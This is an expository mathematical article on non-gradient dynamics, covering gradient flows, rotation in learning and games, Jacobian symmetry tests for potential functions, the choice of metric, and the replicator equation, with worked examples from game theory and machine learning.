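# Non-gradient dynamics: cycling and rotation in learning and games

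## Gradient flows, rotating flows and games

Non-gradient dynamics are processes for which no single function has a steepest uphill or downhill direction that matches the direction of motion at every point. They occur when neural networks train against each other, when strategies compete in a population, and in mechanics, where a frictionless pendulum swings forever. Learning is more familiar as descent, in which a program makes repeated adjustments that each lower its loss, a number that measures its errors. The loss then serves as a single measure of progress. Without such a measure, a process may keep returning to where it began, or it may settle down without having minimized anything in particular. The few terms needed to distinguish these cases come mostly from the theory of differential equations.

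### Potential functions and gradient flows

The state of a process is the list of numbers that specifies its condition at a given moment, such as the weights of a neural network or the share of each strategy in a population. A vector field gives the direction and speed of change at each state. A trajectory is the path the process takes by following the field from a starting state. A rest point is a state where the field is zero, so a process that starts there stays there.

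A gradient flow is motion that always follows the steepest descent (or ascent) of one function. Let V assign a height to every state. Its gradient ∇V, the list of its partial derivatives, points in the direction in which V rises fastest, and the flow dx/dt = −∇V(x) runs the opposite way. V is then a potential function for the field. Rauch's *Gradient Systems* compares the trajectories to those of a skier who keeps to the fall line. The steepest direction can depend on the metric, the rule for measuring the length of a step, but ordinary straight-line length will do for now. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, is the same motion in finite steps. Each step moves the state from x to x − γ∇V(x), where γ is the learning rate.

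A gradient flow, dx/dt = −∇V, cannot cycle. By the chain rule, V changes along a trajectory at the rate ∇V · dx/dt = −|∇V|², which is negative except at rest points. A trajectory that left its starting point and returned would therefore have a lower V at the end than at the start, which is impossible because V has only one value at each point. Venturi uses this argument in *Conservative and gradient systems* to rule out all closed loops, including a loop that leaves a rest point and takes infinitely long to return to it.

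A gradient flow also cannot spiral into a rest point, at least where the linear approximation determines the motion. The Jacobian is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative of the i-th component of the vector field with respect to the j-th variable. For a gradient flow, these entries are the negative second derivatives of V, and the matrix is symmetric because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Its eigenvalues, the rates at which small displacements from a rest point grow or shrink, are therefore real, whereas rotation around a rest point requires complex eigenvalues.

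The proof covers continuous motion, and its conclusion can fail when steps are large. With V = x²/2 and a learning rate of 2, gradient descent alternates between x and −x forever, even though the field has no rotation. Even in continuous time, moving downhill does not guarantee convergence. EPFL's *Global Dynamics of Gradient Systems* contains a proof that a bounded gradient trajectory converges when the rest points are isolated. If they form a continuum, convergence can fail.

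### A family that runs from descent to rotation

One pair of equations covers the main cases:

dx/dt = −ax − by

dy/dt = bx − ay

The distance from the origin shrinks in proportion to e^(−at), so a sets the strength of the pull toward the origin. The angle advances by b radians per unit of time.

With b = 0 and a positive, this is a gradient flow with potential function a(x² + y²)/2, and every trajectory runs straight to the origin. With a = 0 and b positive, every trajectory is a circle, so x² + y² is a constant of motion, meaning a function whose value stays fixed along each trajectory. Lecture notes from Ohio State University prove that energy is a constant of motion in every Hamiltonian system, the class of systems that describes frictionless mechanics. Venturi notes that a "conservative" vector field has a potential function, whereas a "conservative" system has a constant of motion,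 and that gradient flows are in general not conservative systems.

When a and b are both positive, the trajectory spirals inward. The derivative of x² + y² along the motion is −2a(x² + y²), which doesn't depend on b, so x² + y² falls just as it would without the rotation. Yet the field is not the ordinary gradient of any function, because that would require a symmetric Jacobian. The first component responds to y at the rate −b and the second responds to x at the rate b, so the Jacobian is symmetric only if b = 0. Its antisymmetric part, which holds the entries −b and b, is the rotational component of the field, the part that no potential function can account for.

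Gradient trajectories cross the circles of constant x² + y² at right angles, while purely rotating trajectories run along them. With a = 1 and b = 2, the trajectory crosses each circle at about 63 degrees from the straight line to the origin. One full turn takes π units of time, during which the distance from the origin falls to about 4% of its initial value.

A Lyapunov function never increases along any trajectory, and it is strict if it decreases everywhere except at rest points. For the inward spiral, x² + y² is a strict Lyapunov function. For the circles it is only a weak one, because it stays constant. The Jacobian at a rest point does not always distinguish these two cases. An exercise in the University of Utah's *M5470 M2 practice* uses the system dx/dt = −y − x³ and dy/dt = x − y³. Its Jacobian at the origin is the same as that of the pure circles with b = 1, but x² + y² changes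 at the rate −2(x⁴ + y⁴), so every trajectory outside the origin moves inward.

### Three claims of decreasing strength

When someone describes a process as "optimizing" something, the description may rest on any of three claims.

The strongest claim is that the process follows a gradient in a metric fixed beforehand. This determines a single function, up to an additive constant, and predicts the direction of motion at every state. The metric must be fixed beforehand because many more processes would qualify if it could be chosen afterwards to fit the motion.

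A weaker claim than being a gradient flow is that some function strictly decreases along the process. The inward spiral satisfies this weaker claim but is not a gradient flow, at least in the ordinary metric. Such a function need not be unique, so finding one does not identify the objective. With a = 1 and b = 2, both x² + y² and x² + 2y² fall along every trajectory, the latter at the rate 2(x − y)² + 2y². The first function weighs errors in x and y equally, while the second counts errors in y double. The motion is consistent with either as the objective, but it does exclude some candidates, such as x² + 10y², which rises at the state (1, 1).

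The weakest claim is that the process converges. Another of the Utah exercises shows that a process can converge without having a continuous function that strictly decreases along its trajectories. In polar coordinates, let dr/dt = r(1 − r²) and dθ/dt = 1 − cos θ. Every trajectory except the one resting at the origin converges to the point r = 1, θ = 0. A trajectory that starts on the unit circle just past that point has to travel all the way round to reach it. Traced backward in time, the same trajectory also approaches that point, so a continuous function that strictly decreased along it would need two different values there.

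Such cases need a rest point that attracts trajectories without being stable, where "stable" means that trajectories starting close enough to the point stay close to it. If a rest point is both stable and attracting, a decreasing function always exists. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) traces this result to work by Massera and Kurzweil in the 1940s and 1950s. Massera's construction adds up a suitable function of the distance from the rest point over the whole future trajectory. For the spiral, using squared distance gives (x² + y²)/(2a). The total falls because less of the trajectory remains to be added up, whatever caused the motion. So saying that a stably converging process "has a Lyapunov function" adds no information beyond the fact that it converges stably. A function that someone wrote down in advance, for independent reasons, and then found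 to decrease is much better evidence.

If trajectories are bounded and rest points are isolated, each claim implies the next. None of them holds for recurrent motion. A closed orbit does not converge, and *On the existence of limit cycles* (Durey, 2020) notes that a system with a strict Lyapunov function cannot have one. The claims also fail under Poincaré recurrence, where orbits need not close exactly. Almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its start infinitely often, but a continuous function that has decreased along the trajectory, and cannot increase, could not return close to its starting value.

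A training rule can work without following the gradient of an objective. In *Flow Map Learning via Nongradient Vector Flow*, Goldstein, Uppal and colleagues (2026) train image generators with a rule that uses a stop-gradient, which treats part of a formula as constant while differentiating the rest. They show by example that the resulting updates need not be the gradient of any single objective. They also map the updates of a related method, Meanflow, on a toy problem where the goal is to recover a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.0. With the stop-gradient, the update field is not a gradient, but it leads to the right answer. Removing the stop-gradient makes the field a gradient and leads to a standard deviation of about 0.41. According to *Stabilizing Backpropagation Through Time to Learn Complex Physics* (2024), changes to backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients,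 can also add rotation to the update field of a single network.

### Games

Rotation arises most naturally when several learners adapt to one another. A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A pure strategy is a single choice. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to the pure strategies, and the player's payoff is then the average. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a zero-sum game the payoffs always add up to zero, so with two players, one's gain is the other's loss.

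Matching pennies is about the smallest example. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a penny from the second if the coins match and loses one if they differ. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because the loser would always do better by switching. The only equilibrium is mixed, with both players showing heads half the time.

Suppose each player learns by taking small steps in the direction that increases their own payoff. Let p and q be their probabilities of showing heads, and write u = 2p − 1 and v = 2q − 1, so that zero stands for an even split. The first player's average payoff is uv and the second's is −uv. The first player's payoff therefore changes with u at a rate v, which the opponent controls. While the second player favors heads (v > 0), the first moves toward heads. Once the first player favors heads (u > 0), the second moves toward tails, and when the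 second comes to favor tails, the first reverses direction. The equations are du/dt = v and dv/dt = −u, which is the family above with a = 0, turning clockwise. As long as the probabilities stay between 0 and 1, the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance, even though each always moves in the direction that improves their own payoff.

*Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (Zhang, Imani and colleagues, 2026) uses this field as its standard example of cyclic interaction and works out the effect of finite steps. Each step of size η multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the players are 64% further from equilibrium after a hundred steps. For the spiral family, the same calculation shows that steps converge only if η is below 2a/(a² + b²), which is 0.4 when a = 1 and b = 2. A training run that diverges may therefore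 be following a field that would circle or even converge in continuous time.

According to *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks* (2022), the main obstacle to standard gradient methods in general games is that the players' combined gradient lacks a potential function. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) gives conditions under which gradient play is Poincaré recurrent.

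Learning in a game can follow a gradient or rotate. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2020) describes a zero-sum game with a parameter ε. At ε = 0, neither player's gradient depends on the other's choice, the Jacobian is symmetric, and both players simply descend. At ε = 1, the Jacobian is purely antisymmetric. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a team with a single common reward can rotate if its members' separate updates do not add up to the exact gradient of that reward.

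### Where to begin

Where to start depends on what information is available. Equations allow the most analysis, because anyone who has them can compute the Jacobian, check whether it is symmetric, and work through the three claims from strongest to weakest.

A payoff table specifies players' incentives but not how their strategies change over time. To analyze that change, we first determine how far one shared function accounts for every player's gain from switching strategies, and then which learning rule the players follow.

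The states in a training run are too large to write out, but the program can still be probed, so one can measure the rotational component at the states that training visits while monitoring the step size. If only recorded trajectories are available, one must first estimate the field and check whether transitions happen as often in one direction as in reverse. Contest results record who beat whom but contain no motion, so one checks whether a single scale of skill fits them or whether A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

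## Testing known equations for a potential function

If the equations of a process are known, we can calculate whether it is a gradient flow, at least under the Euclidean metric. This requires differentiating the vector field, integrating it along a path, and checking the shape of the region where the equations hold. Let F be the vector field and φ a candidate potential, with F = ∇φ, so that the process climbs φ. If the process descends a function V, then φ = −V.

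### Symmetry of the Jacobian

If F = ∇φ, then ∂F_i/∂x_j and ∂F_j/∂x_i are the same second derivative of φ, so they must be equal for every pair of variables at every state. With n variables, this gives n(n − 1)/2 equations. If even one of them fails at one state, F has no potential function.

Venturi derives the same condition by comparing two routes from x. One takes a small step η and then a small step ξ, and the other takes the same steps in reverse order. Both routes end at the same point, so φ must change by the same amount along each. To leading order, the changes differ by (Jη)·ξ − (Jξ)·η, where J is the Jacobian, and this difference is zero for all steps only if J is symmetric.

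In a game, the symmetry condition concerns only how the players affect each other. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, write out the Jacobian for players who each follow the gradient of their own loss. The entries that involve only one player's parameters are second derivatives of a single loss, so they are automatically symmetric. The Jacobian is asymmetric when the first player's gradient changes with the second player's parameters differently from how the second player's gradient changes with the first player's parameters.

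A single learner can also fail the test, often because something rescales a gradient by an amount that varies with position. Franz, Hoffmann and colleagues (*Drifting Fields are not Conservative*, 2026) found this in drifting, a method that trains an image generator by pulling its samples toward real data and pushing them away from one another. The raw pull is a gradient for the usual distance-based weightings, but dividing it by a local measure of density destroys the symmetry, except when the weighting is a bell curve. *On The Hidden Biases of Flow Matching Samplers* (2025) traces asymmetry in another family of generators to a similar cause. The field there is a weighted average of simple symmetric pieces, and the weights change with position.

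An update rule can lack a potential even when it is designed to optimize an explicit objective. Evolution strategies perturb a model's weights at random and move them toward the perturbations that scored well. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) analyzes a more efficient version that uses low-rank perturbations, and gives an example with the objective cos(x + 2y), where x and y are two of the weights. The true gradient has components in the ratio 1 to 2. With rank-1 perturbations of unit scale, the expected update has components in the ratio 0.5 to 0.4. Its two cross derivatives are therefore unequal, in the ratio 1 to 0.4, so no potential exists.

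### Recovering the potential

When the Jacobian is symmetric, integrating along the straight line from the origin to x recovers the potential:

φ(x) = ∫₀¹ F(tx)·x dt

Franz and colleagues prove that the gradient of this φ is F. Venturi's example is F = (2xy, x²), whose cross derivatives both equal 2x. The integrand is 3t²x²y, so φ = x²y. Differentiating φ is a useful check, because the integral still produces a function when F has no potential, but that function's gradient isn't F.

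An equivalent test is to integrate F around closed loops. If a potential φ exists, the integral around every loop is zero, because φ has the same value at the start and end. For the spiral family dx/dt = −ax − by, dy/dt = bx − ay, the integral around a counterclockwise circle of radius r is 2πbr², with no contribution from the inward pull. One nonzero integral is enough to rule out a potential, but a zero integral around one loop is only weak evidence for one, because opposite rotations inside the loop can cancel.

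### Holes in the domain

A field can pass the derivative test everywhere and still have no potential. The standard example is

F = (−y, x)/(x² + y²),

which makes sense everywhere in the plane except at the origin. Both cross derivatives equal (y² − x²)/(x² + y²)². But on a circle of radius r the field points along the circle with length 1/r, and the circle is 2πr long, so each counterclockwise loop gains 2π whatever its radius. A process that follows this field circles the missing origin forever.

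Near any state, the field is the gradient of the angle around the origin. But the angle increases by 2π on each lap, so it does not have a single value at each point. A symmetric Jacobian does guarantee a potential in a simply connected domain, where any loop can shrink to a point without leaving the domain.

Neural network weights can usually take any real values, so the space they range over has no holes. Variables that wrap around are more likely to cause problems in practice. If the state is an angle θ and dθ/dt = 1, the Jacobian is symmetric because it has only one entry, yet the state repeatedly goes around the circle.

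### Two players with quadratic payoffs

Suppose one player controls x and receives u₁ = −x² + bxy, while the other controls y and receives u₂ = −y² + cxy. Each climbs their own payoff:

dx/dt = −2x + by

dy/dt = −2y + cx

The cross derivatives are b and c, so a potential exists only if b = c. The loop test gives the same condition, since the integral from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is c − 2 through (1, 0) and b − 2 through (0, 1). The straight-line integral gives −x² − y² + (b + c)xy/2 for any b and c, but the gradient of this function matches the field only when b = c. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian are −2 ± √(bc).

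With (b, c) = (1, 1), the potential is φ = −x² − y² + xy, the eigenvalues are −1 and −3, and every trajectory climbs φ to the origin. The players' total payoff is a different function, −(x − y)². Moving from the origin to (1, 1) leaves the total payoff at 0 but lowers φ to −1. So a function that both players climb need not measure their joint welfare.

With (1, 4), the eigenvalues are 0 and −4. Both are real, so trajectories don't spiral, and 2x + y stays constant. Each trajectory follows a straight line toward y = 2x, where every point is at rest. From (1, 0), for example, the players approach (0.5, 1). Real eigenvalues are necessary for a potential but not sufficient. This field is not an ordinary gradient, because a symmetric matrix with distinct eigenvalues has perpendicular eigenvectors and here they meet at about 53 degrees. Rescaling one of the variables would make it a gradient.

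With (1, −4), the eigenvalues are −2 ± 2i. The second player now wants to move away from the first, and the pair spirals inward. Each full turn takes π units of time and shrinks the displacement to about 0.2% of its previous size.

### Models too large for a Jacobian

A model with a million parameters has a Jacobian J with a trillion entries, but automatic differentiation, the technique behind backpropagation, can compute the product Jw for a chosen vector w without forming J, in the time of a few evaluations of F. One can test J for symmetry by drawing two vectors v and w independently from a normal distribution and comparing v·Jw with w·Jv. The two numbers are equal if J is symmetric, and otherwise differ with probability 1 in exact arithmetic. Using the same vector for both would not test symmetry, because the numbers would then be equal for any J.

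The size of the disagreement matters more than its existence, since rounding error alone will produce some. A convenient measure is the antisymmetric share,

λ = ‖(J − Jᵀ)/2‖ / ‖J‖,

where Jᵀ is the transpose of J and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It runs from 0 for a symmetric Jacobian to 1 for a purely antisymmetric one. If the entries of v and w are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then (v·Jw − w·Jv)² averages to ‖J − Jᵀ‖² and (v·Jw)² averages to ‖J‖². Dividing the first average by four times the second therefore estimates λ². Thornton, Béthune and colleagues (2025), in *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo*, use one random vector at a time and compare the whole vectors vᵀJ and Jv, which extracts more information from each draw. *Simulation-Free Differential Dynamics through Neural Conservation Laws*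 (2025) computes the same pair of products for a training penalty on asymmetry.

Published figures follow different conventions. *The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) reports λ. *On Investigating the Conservative Property of Score-Based Generative Models* (Chao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports λ², and Thornton and colleagues' normalized measure is 4λ². For the (1, 4) game, these values are 0.42, 0.18 and 0.72, respectively.

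The order of averaging also affects the result. Chao and colleagues' final formula averages a ratio over random vectors. In the (1, 4) game, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) give ratios of 0.9 and 0.1, which average to 0.5. Summing the numerators and denominators separately before dividing gives the correct value of 0.18.

### Ways to get the wrong answer

A symmetry test can miss asymmetry if it samples too few states. Chao and colleagues prove that a zero average asymmetry implies symmetry everywhere if the sampling can reach every state. Training visits only a small part of the space, so passing the test there shows symmetry only in that part. In the evolution-strategies example, both cross derivatives are zero wherever cos(x + 2y) = 0, so a test at those states would find no asymmetry. Thornton and colleagues tested networks that estimate the gradient of a log-probability for noisy images.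 The Jacobians were nearly symmetric at most noise levels but not when the noise was close to zero.

A small non-gradient share can have large effects. Bigi and colleagues studied models that predict the forces on atoms. True forces are the gradient of an energy, but some models predict forces directly to save time. For one of these, PET-NC, λ was only 0.004 on liquid water, but it approached 1 between distant atoms, where forces are weak and add little to the overall norm. In a simulation that should have conserved energy, the model heated the water by about 7,000 billion degrees per second.

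Another model, ORB, had a λ of 0.015 and heated the water about ten times faster than PET-NC. The loop test gave the opposite ranking. When Bigi and colleagues turned and deformed one water molecule and then returned it to its starting position, the net work was 132 millielectronvolts for PET-NC and 15 for ORB. A single loop samples only one path, so λ was the better guide here.

**Numerical noise.** Both products must use the same batch of data and the same random seed, or the comparison will pick up sampling noise. Running the code at the same precision on a field known to be a gradient shows how much asymmetry comes from rounding alone. Precision can greatly affect results. With ORB's default low-precision arithmetic, Bigi and colleagues relaxed isolated water molecules to a stable shape in 3% of attempts, compared with 69% at higher precision.

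The state of an optimizer with momentum includes its velocity, so testing the gradient of the loss alone can mislead. For the loss x²/2 with no friction, the equations are the same as for matching pennies: dx/dt = p and dp/dt = −x, where p is the velocity. The gradient passes the symmetry test, but x and p move in a circle. Freezing a variable can mislead in a similar way. Franz and colleagues devised a normalization that gives drifting a potential, but only while the generator's output distribution stays fixed. The potential changes as the generator learns, so training descends a series of different functions.

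**Separate learning rates.** If the second player in the (1, 1) game learns four times as fast, the second equation becomes dy/dt = −8y + 4x, and the cross derivatives are now 1 and 4. The updates fail the test even though φ still rises along every trajectory. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, point out that giving each parameter its own learning rate amounts to choosing a different metric. Testing the gradients before the learning rates multiply them shows whether the players share a function, while testing the updates shows whether the motion is steepest ascent in the ordinary metric.

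### Convergence is a separate question

If a field fails the test, no function has it as its ordinary gradient. The process may still converge, as it does in both the (1, 4) and (1, −4) games. Passing the test doesn't guarantee convergence. With b = c = 3, the players climb φ = −x² − y² + 3xy, but one eigenvalue is +1, so they diverge to infinity from almost every starting point.

The atomic models show the same separation in practice. Bigi and colleagues used them to relax samples of liquid water, which amounts to following the forces until they vanish. PET-NC succeeded in 52% of attempts, close to the 58% achieved by the version whose forces come from an energy. For a less accurate pair of models, the corresponding rates were 0% and 59%.

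Franz and colleagues compared drifting with and without a potential and concluded that high-quality images don't require the rotational component. Their best score on handwritten digits supports this. It came from a version with a potential, which reached 7.21 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. The results for another weighting, the Laplacian, support the conclusion less well. The original field, computed exactly as defined, scored 10.95 without a potential, while the version with one scored 29.12 and varied widely between runs.

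## How the choice of metric changes the answer

A field that fails the symmetry test can still be a gradient flow in another metric. The basic test assumes the Euclidean metric, in which the axes are perpendicular and one unit of any variable is the same distance. Changing the metric changes which direction is steepest, and therefore which fields are gradient flows.

### From partial derivatives to a direction

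The partial derivatives of a function f give its rate of change per unit of each variable. They do not determine a direction of motion on their own. The steepest direction is the one in which f changes most for a step of a given length, and finding it also requires a rule for comparing steps in different variables.

The difficulty is clearest when we change units. Suppose a process follows dx/dt = −∂f/∂x, with x in metres. If we switch to millimetres, the derivative becomes a thousand times smaller and each unit of motion covers a thousandth of the distance, so the same rule moves x a million times more slowly. If the other variables keep their units, the path also changes shape. Surace and colleagues note that dividing each variable by its mean or maximum does not solve this, because it replaces an arbitrary learning rate with an arbitrary normalizing constant.

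A related difficulty has been called the "wicked-map problem". A mountaineer plans the steepest route by drawing a line at right angles to the contours on a map. If a wicked hotelier gives the mountaineer a sheared map, the same method produces a different route on the ground, although it still leads to the top.

The problem remains when every quantity is a pure number. In another of their examples, gradient descent adjusts a bell curve to match a target with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. It does so by reducing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. We can describe the curve by its mean and standard deviation, by its mean and variance, or by its mean and precision (one divided by the variance). If the curve starts with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and we use the mean and standard deviation, descent initially raises both at the same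 rate. If we use the variance instead, the standard deviation initially rises a sixteenth as fast as the mean, and if we use the precision, it rises sixteen times as fast.

A metric supplies the missing rule. At each state it is a symmetric matrix G, and hᵀGh is the squared length of a small step h, which must be positive unless h is zero. *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (2025) derives the steepest direction by minimizing f + ∂f·h over steps of fixed length, where ∂f is the list of partial derivatives. At the minimum, Gh is proportional to −∂f. The gradient is therefore

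∇f = G⁻¹∂f.

In the Euclidean metric, G is the identity matrix and the gradient is ∂f. When the coordinates change, the entries of G change so that the motion stays the same.

### Testing a field in a given metric

If F = G⁻¹∂φ, then GF = ∂φ. We can therefore test whether F is a gradient in a metric G chosen in advance by checking whether the Jacobian of GF is symmetric. If it is, and the domain has no holes, integrating GF along a path recovers φ. When G varies with position, the Jacobian of GF includes derivatives of G, so checking GJ for symmetry, where J is the Jacobian of F, is enough only if G is constant.

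The two quadratic players follow dx/dt = −2x + by and dy/dt = −2y + cx. With (b, c) = (1, 4), the field fails the Euclidean test. Now take G = diag(4, 1), which makes a step in x twice as long as an equal step in y. Then

GF = (−8x + 4y, 4x − 2y),

and both cross derivatives are 4. The potential is φ = −(2x − y)², so the players move by steepest ascent toward the line y = 2x. Their paths meet this line at right angles in the new metric.

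Because of the factor of 4, φ changes by four times the first player's gain when that player moves alone, but by exactly the second player's gain when the second moves alone. So φ measures a shared interest only if there is some reason to count the first player's payoff four times as much as the second's.

With (1, −4), no constant metric G makes the dynamics a gradient flow. GJ would be symmetric only if g₁₁ = −4g₂₂, but these diagonal entries of G are squared lengths and must both be positive.

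### Complex eigenvalues rule out every metric

A metric that varies with position doesn't help either. Suppose F = −G⁻¹∂V near a rest point, with G smooth and positive definite there. At the rest point F is zero, so ∂V is zero too. Differentiating F gives a term containing the derivative of G⁻¹, which vanishes because it multiplies ∂V, and a term containing H, the symmetric matrix of second derivatives of V. This leaves J = −G⁻¹H, and therefore

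G^(1/2) J G^(−1/2) = −G^(−1/2) H G^(−1/2).

The right-hand side is symmetric, and the left-hand side is J in different coordinates, with the same eigenvalues. So at a rest point of any gradient flow, J is diagonalizable with real eigenvalues.

If a process has a pair of complex eigenvalues at even one rest point, it is therefore not a gradient flow in any smooth metric that covers that point. The spiral of the (1, −4) players is an example, with eigenvalues −2 ± 2i. The argument applies only at the rest point, and Surace and colleagues explain that a metric built to fit the process can exist if we remove that point.

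For linear systems the condition is also sufficient. *Gradient flows for bounded linear evolution equations* (Renger and Schindler, 2021) gives an explicit construction for dx/dt = Ax. If A = W⁻¹ΛW, where Λ is diagonal with real entries, then G = WᵀW is a metric in which the eigenvectors are perpendicular, and the motion descends −½(Wx)ᵀΛ(Wx). Real eigenvalues alone are not enough. If (b, c) = (1, 0), the first player responds to the second, but the second does not respond to the first. Both eigenvalues are −2, but all the eigenvectors lie along one line, so no metric makes the motion a gradient flow, even though every trajectory converges without circling.

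The condition can hold in a system that visibly circulates. Renger and Schindler give an example in which a system jumps at random among three states at fixed rates. The rates are 1 for the jump 1→2, 3 for 2→3, and 2 for 3→1. In the opposite direction, they are 1 for 1→3, 2 for 3→2, and 0 for 2→1. A single system keeps going around in the order 1, 2, 3. But the probabilities of the three states obey a linear equation with eigenvalues 0, −3 and −6, so they follow a gradient in a suitable metric. If jumps were possible only in the order 1, 2, 3, each at rate 1, two of the eigenvalues would be −1.5 ± 0.87i, and the probabilities would not follow a gradient in any metric.

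The circulation does restrict which function the probabilities can descend. *Characterisation of gradient flows on finite state Markov chains* (2014) proves that this function can be the KL divergence from the long-run distribution only if the chain is time-reversible, meaning that in the long run every jump happens as often as its reverse.

### The Shahshahani metric and the replicator equation

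The shares x₁, …, xₙ of the strategies in a population are positive and sum to 1. They form a simplex, which is a line segment for two strategies and a triangle for three. The Shahshahani metric gives a small change z in the shares the squared length

Σ zᵢ²/xᵢ.

A given change in a share is therefore longer when the share is small.

To find the steepest ascent of a function f, we maximize Σ zᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ over changes of fixed length that keep the total share at 1. The second condition, Σ zᵢ = 0, introduces a constant μ, and the maximum has zᵢ proportional to xᵢ(∂f/∂xᵢ − μ). Because the zᵢ sum to zero, μ must be the average of the derivatives, weighted by the shares. If f is the average payoff Σ xᵢvᵢ and each strategy's payoff vᵢ is fixed, then ∂f/∂xᵢ = vᵢ and the result is

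dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(vᵢ − v̄),

where v̄ is the average payoff. This is the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the average.

*A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski, 2024) proves that in any finite game the replicator equation moves each player in the direction that raises their own payoff most steeply in this metric, with the other players' strategies held fixed. The players' joint motion need not be steepest ascent on any single function. *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (Harper, 2009) describes coupled populations in general as a gradient flow in the combined metric, but matching pennies is a counterexample. The replicator equation has imaginary eigenvalues at that game's equilibrium, so it is not a gradient flow in any metric.

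Legacci and colleagues use a game with one player and two actions, A and B, which pay 0 and 1, to show that the Euclidean metric is unsuitable. There is only one payoff function to increase, yet the equations dx_A/dt = −x_A x_B and dx_B/dt = x_B − x_B² have unequal cross derivatives, −x_A and 0, so they are not a Euclidean gradient in x_A and x_B. The example is weaker than it looks, because the two shares must sum to 1. On the simplex, the state is therefore a single number p = x_B, and dp/dt = p(1 − p) is the derivative of p²/2 − p³/3, just as any continuous field on a line segment is a gradient.

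A third action gives a real failure. Let the actions pay 0, 1 and 2, with shares x₀, x₁ and x₂, so that the average payoff is m = x₁ + 2x₂. The field is

F = (−x₀m, x₁(1 − m), x₂(2 − m)).

Replacing x₀ with 1 − x₁ − x₂ leaves two free variables. Raising x₁ now lowers x₀ by the same amount, so in the Euclidean metric the components to compare are F₁ − F₀ and F₂ − F₀. Their cross derivatives differ by 1 − 3x₁, up to sign, which is zero only where the middle action has a share of one third. The field is therefore not a Euclidean gradient. Comparing the cross derivatives of F₁ and F₂ instead would give a difference of 2x₁ − x₂, which also rules out a potential, but in the metric that treats x₁ and x₂ as perpendicular axes.

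In the Shahshahani metric, the test starts by multiplying each component by 1/xᵢ, which gives (0 − m, 1 − m, 2 − m). The common term −m has no effect because changes in the shares sum to zero. This leaves the constants (0, 1, 2), which are the partial derivatives of the average payoff m, so m is the potential.

Euclidean steepest ascent of the average payoff m would move share from the worst action to the best and leave the middle action's share unchanged. From shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 for the worst, middle and best actions, the replicator equation initially increases the middle action's share at a rate of 0.0425 and the best action's share at 0.0925. The middle action's share grows until m passes 1, and then it shrinks.

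### Kimura's maximum principle

Population geneticists met the same issue decades earlier. Kimura's maximum principle, which Edwards dates to 1958 in *On Kimura's maximum principle in the genetical theory of natural selection* (1974), holds that natural selection changes gene frequencies in the direction that increases mean fitness fastest. Let xᵢ be the frequency of variant i of a gene, and aᵢⱼ the chance that an individual with variants i and j survives to adulthood. Variant i then has fitness fᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ, and the frequencies follow the replicator equation.

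In the Shahshahani metric, the trajectories of the replicator equation cross the contours of mean fitness at right angles. In the Euclidean metric they generally do not, which is why Sigmund (1984), in *The Maximum Principle for Replicator Equations*, remarks that the principle looks wrong at first. The proof relies on aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ, which holds here because an individual with variants i and j is the same as one with j and i. This symmetry makes fᵢ the partial derivative of half the mean fitness, which is therefore the potential. The potential rises at a rate equal to the variance of fitness, a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection.

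In games, the payoff to i against j usually differs from the payoff to j against i. Sigmund proves that the replicator equation with payoffs aᵢⱼ is a Shahshahani gradient exactly when

aᵢⱼ + aⱼₖ + aₖᵢ = aᵢₖ + aₖⱼ + aⱼᵢ

for every three strategies. The sum of payoffs around each three-cycle must be the same in both directions. Mean payoff rises at the maximal rate only under the stricter condition that the payoff matrix is symmetric.

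Some processes lie between these two conditions, climbing a potential while mean fitness falls. Sigmund's example has the potential x₁ + x₂², so type 1 has a constant fitness of 1 and type 2 has a fitness of twice its own share. When type 1 has slightly more than half the population, it is fitter and takes over. As it spreads, mean fitness falls from 1 to 0.875 at x₁ = 3/4, then returns to 1.

If even the cycle condition fails, there may be no potential in any metric. *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems* (Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov, 2017) analyzes a hypercycle, a ring of three types in which each helps the next to reproduce. With helping strengths of 0.25, 0.3 and 0.35, the population settles at a mean fitness of about 0.098. A different mixture would give 0.101, so a population that starts there loses about 3% of its mean fitness. The eigenvalues at the rest point are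 complex (−0.049 ± 0.085i), so the population spirals in and no metric turns the process into a gradient flow.

### What justifies a metric

In n variables, a metric consists of n(n + 1)/2 functions of position, so without restrictions there are many metrics to choose from. The choice affects which function the process appears to optimize. *On Lyapunov functions and gradient flow structures in linear consensus systems* (Mangesius and Delvenne, 2015) studies networks in which each node moves toward its neighbors' values, with equal influence in both directions. In the Euclidean metric, this motion is gradient descent on the disagreement across links. In another metric, the same motion is gradient descent on the total squared distance from the average. To say that the process optimizes one of these functions, we need a reason for choosing the metric that does not come from the motion itself.

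**Invariance.** For probability distributions, the leading candidate is the Fisher information metric. If p depends on parameters θ, its entries are

Gᵢⱼ = E[(∂ log p/∂θᵢ)(∂ log p/∂θⱼ)],

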